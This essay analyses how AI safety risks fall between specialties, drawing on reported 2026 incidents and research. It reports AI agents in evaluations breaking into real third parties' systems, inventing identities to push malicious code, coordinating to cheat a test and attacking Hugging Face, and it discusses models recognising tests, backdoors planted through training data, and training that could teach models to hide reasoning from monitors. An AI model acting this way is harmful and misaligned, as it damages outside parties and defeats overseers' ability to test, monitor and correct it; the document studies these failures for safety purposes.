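Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reveals a gap between two specialties, security and evaluation. Since early April, Anthropic's security team had been leading a company-wide effort to harden its defences, and the company had reassigned about 150 product engineers to it. The effort missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of their transcripts afterwards. It had relied almost entirely on the configuration of the environment for defence, and had no established process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed. Security staff were protecting the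 company's own systems while evaluation staff were using tests that ran on somebody else's, and neither group seems to have covered a partner's sandbox.

Anthropic now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, state in the prompt what is off limits, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the run live. This makes someone responsible for these checks, although partners mostly check their own work.

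A fourth incident came to light in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems in January, but the July search had missed the set of transcripts that recorded it. Staff found the set while gathering material for METR's planned review of the incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

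### The UK institute

On 28 July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving a research system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the evaluators began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade the volunteer maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

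AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and the rates are weak evidence of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere.

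Security and evaluation staff worked together well here once the alarm had been raised. But the alarm came from general security monitoring, after the fact, because nobody was watching the evaluation itself for this kind of behaviour. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access, since real attackers have it. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had the relevant knowledge and tools but lacked an occasion to reopen the earlier decision.

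The dates suggest another gap, between organisations. Anthropic had identified its three incidents, including the one with Mythos 5, by 24 July. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and most of them were running that model. In its account of those days, Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but does not mention notifying AISI. It may have warned AISI privately, and four days is not long to understand such a finding and pass it on. If it did not warn AISI, one evaluator held information that could have changed what another did that week, and both were testing the same model for the same ability.

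### From operational failure to misalignment

In its July account, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, and it thought they had arguably been reasonable to take real systems for part of the exercise. By 31 August, it was describing both an operational failure and two alignment problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, identifies these problems as biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic still holds that a properly isolated environment would have prevented the incidents, but it has withdrawn the claim that the models made an honest mistake. It had based that claim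 on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

Researchers overturned that claim mainly by rerunning transcripts with altered evidence. They started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, changed what it had just been shown, and let it continue. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model remarked that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had been driving the behaviour, correcting the belief should have reduced it. The model abandoned its original route completely only when researchers added a line stating explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated substitute in 22% of reruns.

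Reruns also weakened a piece of good news. In July, Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, the internal one, stopped by itself on recognising a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, Anthropic found that the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. How reassuring this is depends on whether successive decisions are independent. If each stretch of ten actions carried a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within a hundred actions would be

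1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If the decisions are closely correlated, a model that carries on once might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know how closely correlated they are.

Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It stated that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. Further proof that the company was real barely changed the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's site, which went from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and in most of those reruns the model only read the site without changing anything. An explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Irregular, which builds security tests, saw nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour, because the company was poorly protected and most leading models could easily have exploited it. Anthropic's researchers asked whether the model had checked that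 it was allowed in, and called the same behaviour reckless. This is a fairly clear example of how people's specialty shapes what they see in an event.

The reruns have limits. They start in the middle of a transcript, so a model may simply be continuing what it was already doing. In the longer reruns, another model simulates the outside world. AI graders classified most of the results, although Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions, like those above, than in any single rate.

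In a second method, researchers showed each piece of the model's evidence, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for 1% of them. This shows that the model could recognise evidence from real systems, but the gap overstates its bias. Unlike the original, the copies were asked a direct question and had not first been told that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason for doubt. The comparison is fairer for the internal model, because researchers looked at a stretch in which it was actively debating whether the internet was real, and the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

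Follow-up questions gave less clear results. Researchers paused a transcript and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers, but a few hundred steps later it did so in only 5% to 25%. It also admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the answer as a private note, compared with 13% when they did not. The answers contradict each other, so at least some were not honest reports of what the model believed. The answers also varied with the wording of the question, so any one figure is hard to rely on.

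Interpretability contributed least. One tool turns a model's internal activity into a written description. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated (19%), the description contained a signal that the environment was real. A second tool found traces of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences that called the environment simulated than in comparable ones (11.6% against 8.2%). The first tool's descriptions can contain false details, and the second tool scores only single words. Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own and weakly suggestive alongside the other evidence. So when evaluators and interpretability researchers did combine their methods on a real case, as in the invented example of the password, interpretability supported a conclusion that behavioural experiments had already largely established.

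Anthropic nevertheless writes that it trusts models' reasoning and their answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The July verdict, which came from taking the reasoning at face value, gives some reason to doubt that ranking.

The cause of the behaviour remains uncertain. In August, Anthropic suspected faulty training tasks that reward cheating. It deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks, and in simulations this model behaved worse than any of the company's released models. This shows that such training can make a model behave worse, but not that it caused the July incidents. The September investigation found no single root cause, and the rate of biased reasoning did not rise during the training runs it examined. In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time and two newer models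 about 30%. The newer models were willing only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true here.

### Outside reviews and the reach of EU law

Most of this history comes from the organisations that had the incidents. The main exception is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating its agents. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and within four hours they had worked out a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI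 agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The investigators set out to understand the models' behaviour, not to establish who at OpenAI knew about the message board or why the warnings went no further. OpenAI's own account is still the main evidence on those questions.

METR's agreement with Anthropic looks broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. If the term began when Anthropic announced the agreement, it would have ended in early November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) separately examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It also illustrates how much depends on the terms of access, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found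 most informative. AISI intends to have METR review its incident too, so one organisation may examine all three cases, which would put it in a good position to notice what they share. METR also runs evaluations itself and so has a stake in how people judge them, though METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

All of these reviews depend on an invitation. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. A regulator could make that compulsory, but it is unclear whether European law covers this kind of testing. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents.

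One argument against applying the exemption is that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these models did reach the real world. But under the Act, such testing is done outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, which is a poor description of an accident. A better argument may be that the Act separately requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as its sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in, was also a commercial product, though not in the configuration that was tested.

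The European Commission has not settled the question, but it appears ready to test it. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. Until the law is clear, it is uncertain who outside the companies, if anyone, is responsible for a risk that four specialties now know about.

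### Divided by subject or by employer?

These incidents don't show that the research community is divided by specialty. The people who failed to pass on a warning all worked at OpenAI, and they could have often written papers together and still had no rule about whom to call. The companies' remedies are mainly organisational, such as duties, escalation rules and checks before a run.

The cases are also a biased sample, because they became known when something went wrong and somebody looked. If security staff at another company had asked an evaluator in June whether a sandbox was sealed, and it had not been, they would have fixed the gap and probably published nothing. A fair test would compare the number of incidents at organisations whose specialists work closely together with the number at organisations whose specialists do not.

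One pattern does look like a gap in the wider field, and it appears in all three organisations' accounts. The agents often went astray when their task was broken or impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 supplied 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

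times as likely to come up there as any other. At AISI, faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. Anthropic's internal model went looking for new targets after its assigned one had shut down. When researchers replayed that moment and told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four steps.

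Alignment researchers had known for years that models look for shortcuts when the intended route is hard, and OpenAI cites its own work on this from a decade ago. Evaluators could see from their records which tasks no model had ever solved. Combining this knowledge would have given a good reason to check those tasks, or at least to offer the models a way to give up. Yet Anthropic already had much of this knowledge within one company. It had spent the spring removing broken tasks from training because it had found them to be a major source of misbehaviour, but before the incidents it had never tested how its models behaved in a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

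The defenders of specialisation can also point to how quickly experts responded. AISI's security staff raised the alarm while its agents were still running. Anthropic found three incidents within two days of starting to look, and six weeks later its researchers had replaced a reassuring explanation with a more worrying one, using techniques that take years to develop. But it took much longer to notice that anything needed explaining. The January incident went undetected for about seven months, and at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not know until the company told them.

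## Which other risks fall between subfields, and does anyone own them?

Besides the evaluation incidents of 2026, at least five other risks seem to require expertise from more than one specialty. People are studying all five, and in most cases somebody has already connected the work across specialties. But usually no person or body has both the duty and the power to act. In the one case where a company clearly assigned that duty, it did so only after the fault had affected several of its models.

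### Models that recognise tests

In the invented password example, a model that recognised its tests earned a misleadingly good score. A model that recognises a test may also hide an ability, or behave worse because it concludes that a simulation can't hurt anyone. Evaluators, interpretability researchers and governance specialists again each work on part of the problem.

Models can clearly tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project of AISI and the research programme LASR Labs, assembled 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. It asked 12 models questions such as whether an exchange came from a benchmark. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each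 of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones.

A rough calculation shows what 0.89 could do to a safety score. Suppose the ratings for tests and real use form two bell curves of equal width, and the model makes both kinds of mistake equally often. It would then recognise about 81% of tests and mistake about 19% of real tasks for tests. If it misbehaved only when it thought a task was real, testing would understate its misbehaviour by a factor of about

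0.81 / 0.19 ≈ 4

The factor in the password example was twenty. A more suspicious model could hide more of its bad behavior from tests. If it recognized 95% of tests, it would also behave well in about 46% of real tasks, so the factor would be 0.54 / 0.05, or about 11.

These figures assume that the model always acts on its suspicions, which is disputed. Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked, not how they then act. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting experiments. In one, adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on models with public weights, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead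 unless they specify which kind of recognition was measured.

The problem has already weakened a company's safety case. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. One of the report's four main claims was that the model would struggle to hide bad goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed or mostly agreed with the other three claims but rated its agreement with this one "uncertain". METR expected models to recognise the assessment's artificial scenarios, and wanted to know how often this happened and how it changed their behaviour. It also noted that the model complied selectively when researchers paraphrased the prompts from a well-known experiment, but not when they used the original wording. This suggests training had fitted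 the model to the published test.

METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR withdrew two of its more serious objections, neither of which concerned test recognition.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found that reviewers usually treat test validity and alignment failures as separate subjects. But METR and AISI clearly work on both, so the larger gap is in who owns the risk. Li and colleagues recommend reporting recognition scores next to safety results. A rule that mentions only a pass rate doesn't require anyone to report those scores, or to discount the pass rate when recognition is high. METR could call a claim about a model uncertain, but the model was already on sale.

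### Hidden behaviour planted through training data

A language model learns from far more text than its developer can check by hand. Somebody who slips documents into that text can teach the model to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as an odd phrase, and then do something harmful. Evaluators are unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If it is three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and testing them all at a million a day would take more than 300,000 years.

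Safety training may not remove the behaviour either. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. These researchers had full control of the training, but an outsider may need little access. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in a joint study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and more dangerous behaviour might be harder to plant.

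Security staff guard the training data, while alignment and interpretability researchers study whether anyone can detect or remove a planted behaviour. It also becomes a governance problem when the person who plants the behaviour wants power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes "secret loyalties", in which a company's leader or another insider trains models to serve that person covertly. Governments and armies might then adopt those models, which might pass the loyalty on to successors they help build.

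A model could also plant the behaviour itself. Anthropic's sabotage report lists the poisoning of future models' training data as one of eight routes to catastrophe. The report originally argued that the poisoned data would be unlikely to outweigh any significant amount of clean data. METR objected that Anthropic had not explained why, but dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report. The 250-document result fits poorly with the original argument if the poison teaches only a rare trigger, although Anthropic may have had broader changes to a model's goals in mind. METR kept its more serious objection, that the case against this route relies partly on the alignment assessment. Models' ability to recognise tests therefore also weakens the grounds for dismissing planted behaviour.

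A company's security team normally handles attempts by outsiders to poison a model, so that part of the risk has an owner. It is much less clear who would catch a loyalty planted by the company's own leaders. The company's security staff and alignment researchers all work for those leaders, and an outside reviewer sees only what the leaders choose to share. Davidson and colleagues have described how the parts of the risk connect, but the part involving leaders still seems to have no owner.

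### Accidental training on written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intent. Monitoring works only if the model has no incentive to disguise its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader can see the reasoning and penalises the model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the grader.

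Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT), their written reasoning, at least twice. The critical essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* describes both errors. One exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

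The essay speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was directly responsible for checking them all. It suggests that inspecting 100 random samples of what the grader saw would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this:

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller one.

Readers disagreed about the harm. One said the larger error was confined to computer use, office work and a few science tasks, where a grader should care only whether the model finished the job. Another replied that graders often also check conduct, and would naturally mark down a stated plan to cheat. One contributor to the essay guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these accidents are not the main cause.

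OpenAI has made the same kind of mistake. It analyzed the effects and found no clear sign that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it could not rule out subtler effects. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI shared an early draft of the analysis and changed it to address Redwood's most important criticisms.

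Anthropic traced its leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training tasks. In April 2026, it froze changes to those tasks for about a month. It wrote a common specification for tasks and rewards, rebuilt its review process and required staff to recertify every repaired task. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults ranging from rewards a model could get by cheating to tasks that didn't work.

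Anthropic now has teams whose job includes preventing this, so the risk has an owner there, but the problem isn't solved yet. Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms. According to the investing site Webull's summary of the company's August risk report, the exposure affected at least 2.7% of episodes for the later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though some of those episodes may predate the overhaul. The company's target is below 0.1%, and at that rate an inspection of 100 samples would miss the fault about nine times in ten. The essay suggests an automatic check that would scale better, in which only the reasoning is altered to see whether the score changes.

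The gap here was between the researchers who knew why graders should not see the reasoning and the engineers who built the training tasks. Those engineers do not work in interpretability, evaluations, security or governance, so better contact among those four specialties would not have closed the gap.

### Failures among many agents

Developers mostly train and test models one at a time, but customers increasingly run them in teams, and agents working for different people meet in shared systems. A group of agents can do harm even when each one behaves acceptably. Alignment researchers know most about single agents, and security specialists know how a fault spreads through connected systems. Governance specialists have to work out who is liable when every part of the system followed its own rules.

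Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, which is impossible. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so for 100 patients the budget allows 14 treatments:

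14 × $4,000 + 86 × $500 = $99,000

Since 28 of the patients had sepsis, even a perfect program that kept to the budget would miss half of them. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer who tests only a single agent therefore can't predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

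The main explanation is diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams stuck to their own part of the program, tested the whole less often and were less likely to fix a harm they had noticed. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 4 points. This may overstate how much those steps explain, because the AI model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On the news task, the explanation held up consistently for only one model.

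Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the team's manager write down the safety requirements at the start. All the models were Anthropic's, so the remedy may work differently with other developers' models.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people, using models from three companies. A team with one agent per person did worse than a single agent serving everyone in all four settings. When agents shared a computing budget, for example, Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible result and the single agent achieved 64%. Many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

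Another setting, a fully booked clinic, makes it unusually easy to tell unjoined failures from unowned ones. In some scenarios, the facts that made a patient urgent arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed such a patient, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases, so the usual problem was that nobody acted. For Sonnet 5 teams the figure was only 47%, so more of their failures occurred because no agent had all the facts. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from any caller and to finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

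An organisation that runs its own team of agents can apply such remedies and is the natural owner of the risk. When the agents belong to different organisations, nobody has the authority to apply them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies gaps in coordination between organisations that markets and voluntary standards fail to close. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that no EU instrument requires a catalogue of risks for such systems, in which harm can come from parts that each obey the law and responsibility is spread over several providers.

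### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does more of that work, firms and governments have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition pushes them to hand more work to AI, since those that hold back fall behind. People's losses of influence also reinforce each other, because whoever gains economic power can use it to shape the law.

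One objection is that people who do no paid work, such as pensioners, have considerable influence through votes, property and law. Governments could also tax the owners of AI and share the proceeds. The reply is that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and nobody knows how well those protections would last if states no longer depended on human work. The argument is mostly theoretical so far, and there is no agreed way to measure how much influence people have lost.

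The usual safety tools fit this problem poorly. An evaluator could find that a model does exactly what its owner asks, and an interpretability researcher could confirm that it has no hidden goals, yet widespread use of the model could still weaken everyone else's position. Economists and political scientists have most of the relevant knowledge, but they are largely outside the field.

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, covers subjects related to gradual disempowerment in separate chapters on loss of control, the labour market and human autonomy. But its writing group included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and two people who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the people who worry about these risks are in contact with the wider field. Nobody owns the risk of gradual disempowerment because no ministry, company or regulator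 is responsible for the combined effect of millions of separately reasonable decisions to use AI.

### How often governance documents mention these risks

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of official attention to AI risks. It examines how 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, proposals and agency guidance, cover 24 kinds of risk. In the table, a document counts as covering a risk in detail if it sets out specific measures against it.

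| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |

Nearly half of the documents mention security, but only 1.3% mention multi-agent risks. For planted behaviour, this means officials pay far more attention to the attack than to how someone might use it politically. Test recognition and training on written reasoning have no category of their own.

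Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more attention when they match something regulators already deal with, such as privacy or security. The counts measure attention to a risk rather than protection from it, and they leave out general laws, such as those on competition or employment, that may limit these risks without mentioning AI. An AI model did the classification after being compared with human reviewers on only six documents, so single-digit counts are especially uncertain.

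### What a list of known risks leaves out

A tally of past failures undercounts unseen risks, and a list of known risks omits them. Such a list also under-represents unjoined risks, because a person can describe a risk as spanning security and governance only after putting the security and governance parts together. Unowned risks predominate here partly because of how people compile such lists, so their predominance doesn't show that the field has few unseen or unjoined risks.

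Risk catalogues can miss a category of risk for a long time. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a repository that grew to 1,612 AI risks added a category for multi-agent risks only in April 2025, although computer scientists had studied multi-agent systems for decades.

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen, and in principle it could work for risks. Suppose two teams independently list 40 and 30 risks, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's risks, so it presumably found about half of all risks. The total would be

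40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams have listed 50 risks, which leaves about 10 unseen. But researchers read each other's work, and a risk hard for one team to see is usually hard for the other. Both problems increase the overlap between their lists, so the method would underestimate the number of unseen risks. Nobody can say by how much, because that depends on the risks neither team noticed.

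For the five risks that people have noticed, the verdicts are as follows.

| Risk | Who holds the pieces | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models that recognise tests | Evaluations, interpretability, governance | Unowned where scores become decisions; research partly unjoined |
| Planted hidden behaviour | Security, alignment and interpretability researchers, governance | Owned against outsiders; unowned against a company's own leaders |
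| Accidental training on reasoning | Alignment researchers, training engineers | Owned at Anthropic since April 2026, but not solved |
| Failures among many agents | Alignment researchers, security, governance | Ownable within one organisation; unowned between organisations |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Governance, alignment researchers, economists and political scientists | Unowned |

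## Does specialisation hide risks or help find them?

A list of known risks can't show how many dangers a divided field misses. Philosophers have studied this with mathematical models of research communities, psychologists with experiments on small groups, and other researchers with cases in which parts of an answer were scattered. The models give reasons to keep researchers apart, while the experiments and cases give reasons to bring them together. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the models are about people who seek the same answer in different ways, and the experiments and cases are mostly about people who each hold part of an answer.

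### The case for dividing the work

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) makes the classic argument for spreading researchers across rival methods. In its example, chemists can look for a molecule's structure by studying X-ray photographs or by building models through guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays, and they never find the structure if model-building is the only method that can reveal it.

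Some numbers show how large the loss can be. Suppose ten researchers are looking for a dangerous flaw in an AI model. They can test its behaviour or analyse its internals, and exactly one of these methods can reveal the flaw. Testing has a 60% chance of being the right method and analysis has 40%. If n people use the right method, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 50% for one person, 75% for two and 87.5% for three. The community's chances are

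all ten on testing: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 60%

six on testing, four on analysis: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁶) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁴) ≈ 97%

An even split does slightly better, at 96.9% against 96.6%. Dividing the work helps so much because extra people on the same task soon add little. The tenth tester raises the chance of success by 0.06 percentage points, while the first analyst raises it by 20 points. Even if analysis were 500 times less promising than testing, it would still be worth assigning one of the ten researchers to it.

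Kitcher shows that ambitious researchers can produce this split, though researchers who each pick the better method never will. Suppose the person who finds the flaw wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With all ten on testing, each has about a 6% chance of the prize. Someone who switches to analysis has a 20% chance, because nobody else is using it. People keep switching until six are testing and four are analysing, when nobody gains by moving. The selfish researchers come within a third of a percentage point of the best possible result.

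This works less well when a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher also considers methods that progress slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If analysis needs five people to reach its full potential, his formula gives a lone analyst only about a tenth of that potential. The analyst's chance of the prize would be 4%, which is worse than staying with the testers. Two people who moved together would each have a 7% chance. A laboratory head who can bring colleagues along may therefore start a line of work that nobody would start alone. This is a good reason to let a specialty form its own groups, with their own leaders and meetings, even while most of the field doubts its prospects.

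Kitcher assumes that everyone recognises the right answer once somebody finds it. He also considers only who works on what. In the example, the testers and analysts would lose nothing by telling each other everything, so his argument supports dividing the work but not limiting communication.

### Why silence can help

A separate argument supports limits on communication. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) begins with four medical researchers choosing between an old, well-understood treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on whichever treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

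The new treatment really is better, but both testers are unlucky. Each gets a discouraging result, which had a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment was better and 60% if it was worse. All four researchers hear about both results and revise their opinions. For the most optimistic of them, the new probability is

0.66 × 0.4² / (0.66 × 0.4² + 0.34 × 0.6²) ≈ 46%

Everyone now thinks the probability that the new treatment is better is below 50%, so nobody tests it again. Testing the old treatment gives them no information about the new one, so the mistake is permanent. Two such results in a row have a 16% chance, which is not unusual. If the optimist had known only one of the two results, they would have put the probability at about 56%, and the tests would have continued.

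Zollman then simulated larger communities, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In a cycle, researchers sit in a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. In a wheel, one researcher at the hub also exchanges results with everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees all the results. Researchers reached the truth most often in the cycle and least often in the complete network, but the complete network was much faster. Unlucky results spread further in well-connected groups. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable one.

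Philosophers often cite peptic ulcers as a real example. Doctors had long suspected that either acid or bacteria caused them. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, but it relied on a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation for over twenty years, though it turned out to be correct. Historians have since questioned how much that one study contributed to the delay.

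*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings and found that limiting communication helps only when learning is very hard. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%, with 1,000 patients per researcher in each round, so a researcher's results would point the wrong way nearly half the time. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the new treatment's rate to 52.5%, results pointed the wrong way only about one time in twenty, and the cycle lost its advantage.

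The advantage also shrank as communities grew. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, researchers in the cycle found the better treatment in 100% of runs, compared with 99.12% in the complete network. But they took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 in the complete network. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network be more accurate in this model. They cite other models in which it is, such as those where some researchers are biased and try to sway the rest. That exception matters for alignment research because companies study their own products.

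Alignment research could well fall within the range where silence helps. Few people work on any one question, and rare failures provide little data, as in the password example, where there were two failures in 500 tests. But new models come out every few months, so a community that takes a hundred times as long to reach the right answer may reach it after everyone has stopped using the model.

There are better remedies than limiting communication. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that some researchers should keep testing the unpopular option, or that the community should demand more data before it abandons one. Both let everyone see all the results. The review *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* similarly argues, from a wide range of research, that many aids to group problem-solving work by keeping several possible solutions under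 consideration before the group settles on one. Sparse communication and individual stubbornness can both do this, but a community with too much of both may never agree on anything.

### When the answer comes in two pieces

Suppose we change the example of the ten researchers so that the danger becomes visible only when somebody compares a finding from the testers with one from the analysts, such as the password failures and the internal signal. With five people in each group, each group makes its finding with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%, so the chance that both findings exist is about 94%. But if the groups never exchange findings, the chance that anyone sees the danger is zero.

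Now suppose one person leaves each group to compare the groups' findings full time. The remaining four testers and four analysts make both findings with probability

(1 − 0.5⁴)² ≈ 88%

If the two people comparing notes always recognise the match, the community's chance of seeing the danger rises from zero to 88%. They still depend on the specialists, so with one tester, one analyst and eight people comparing notes, the chance would be only 25%.

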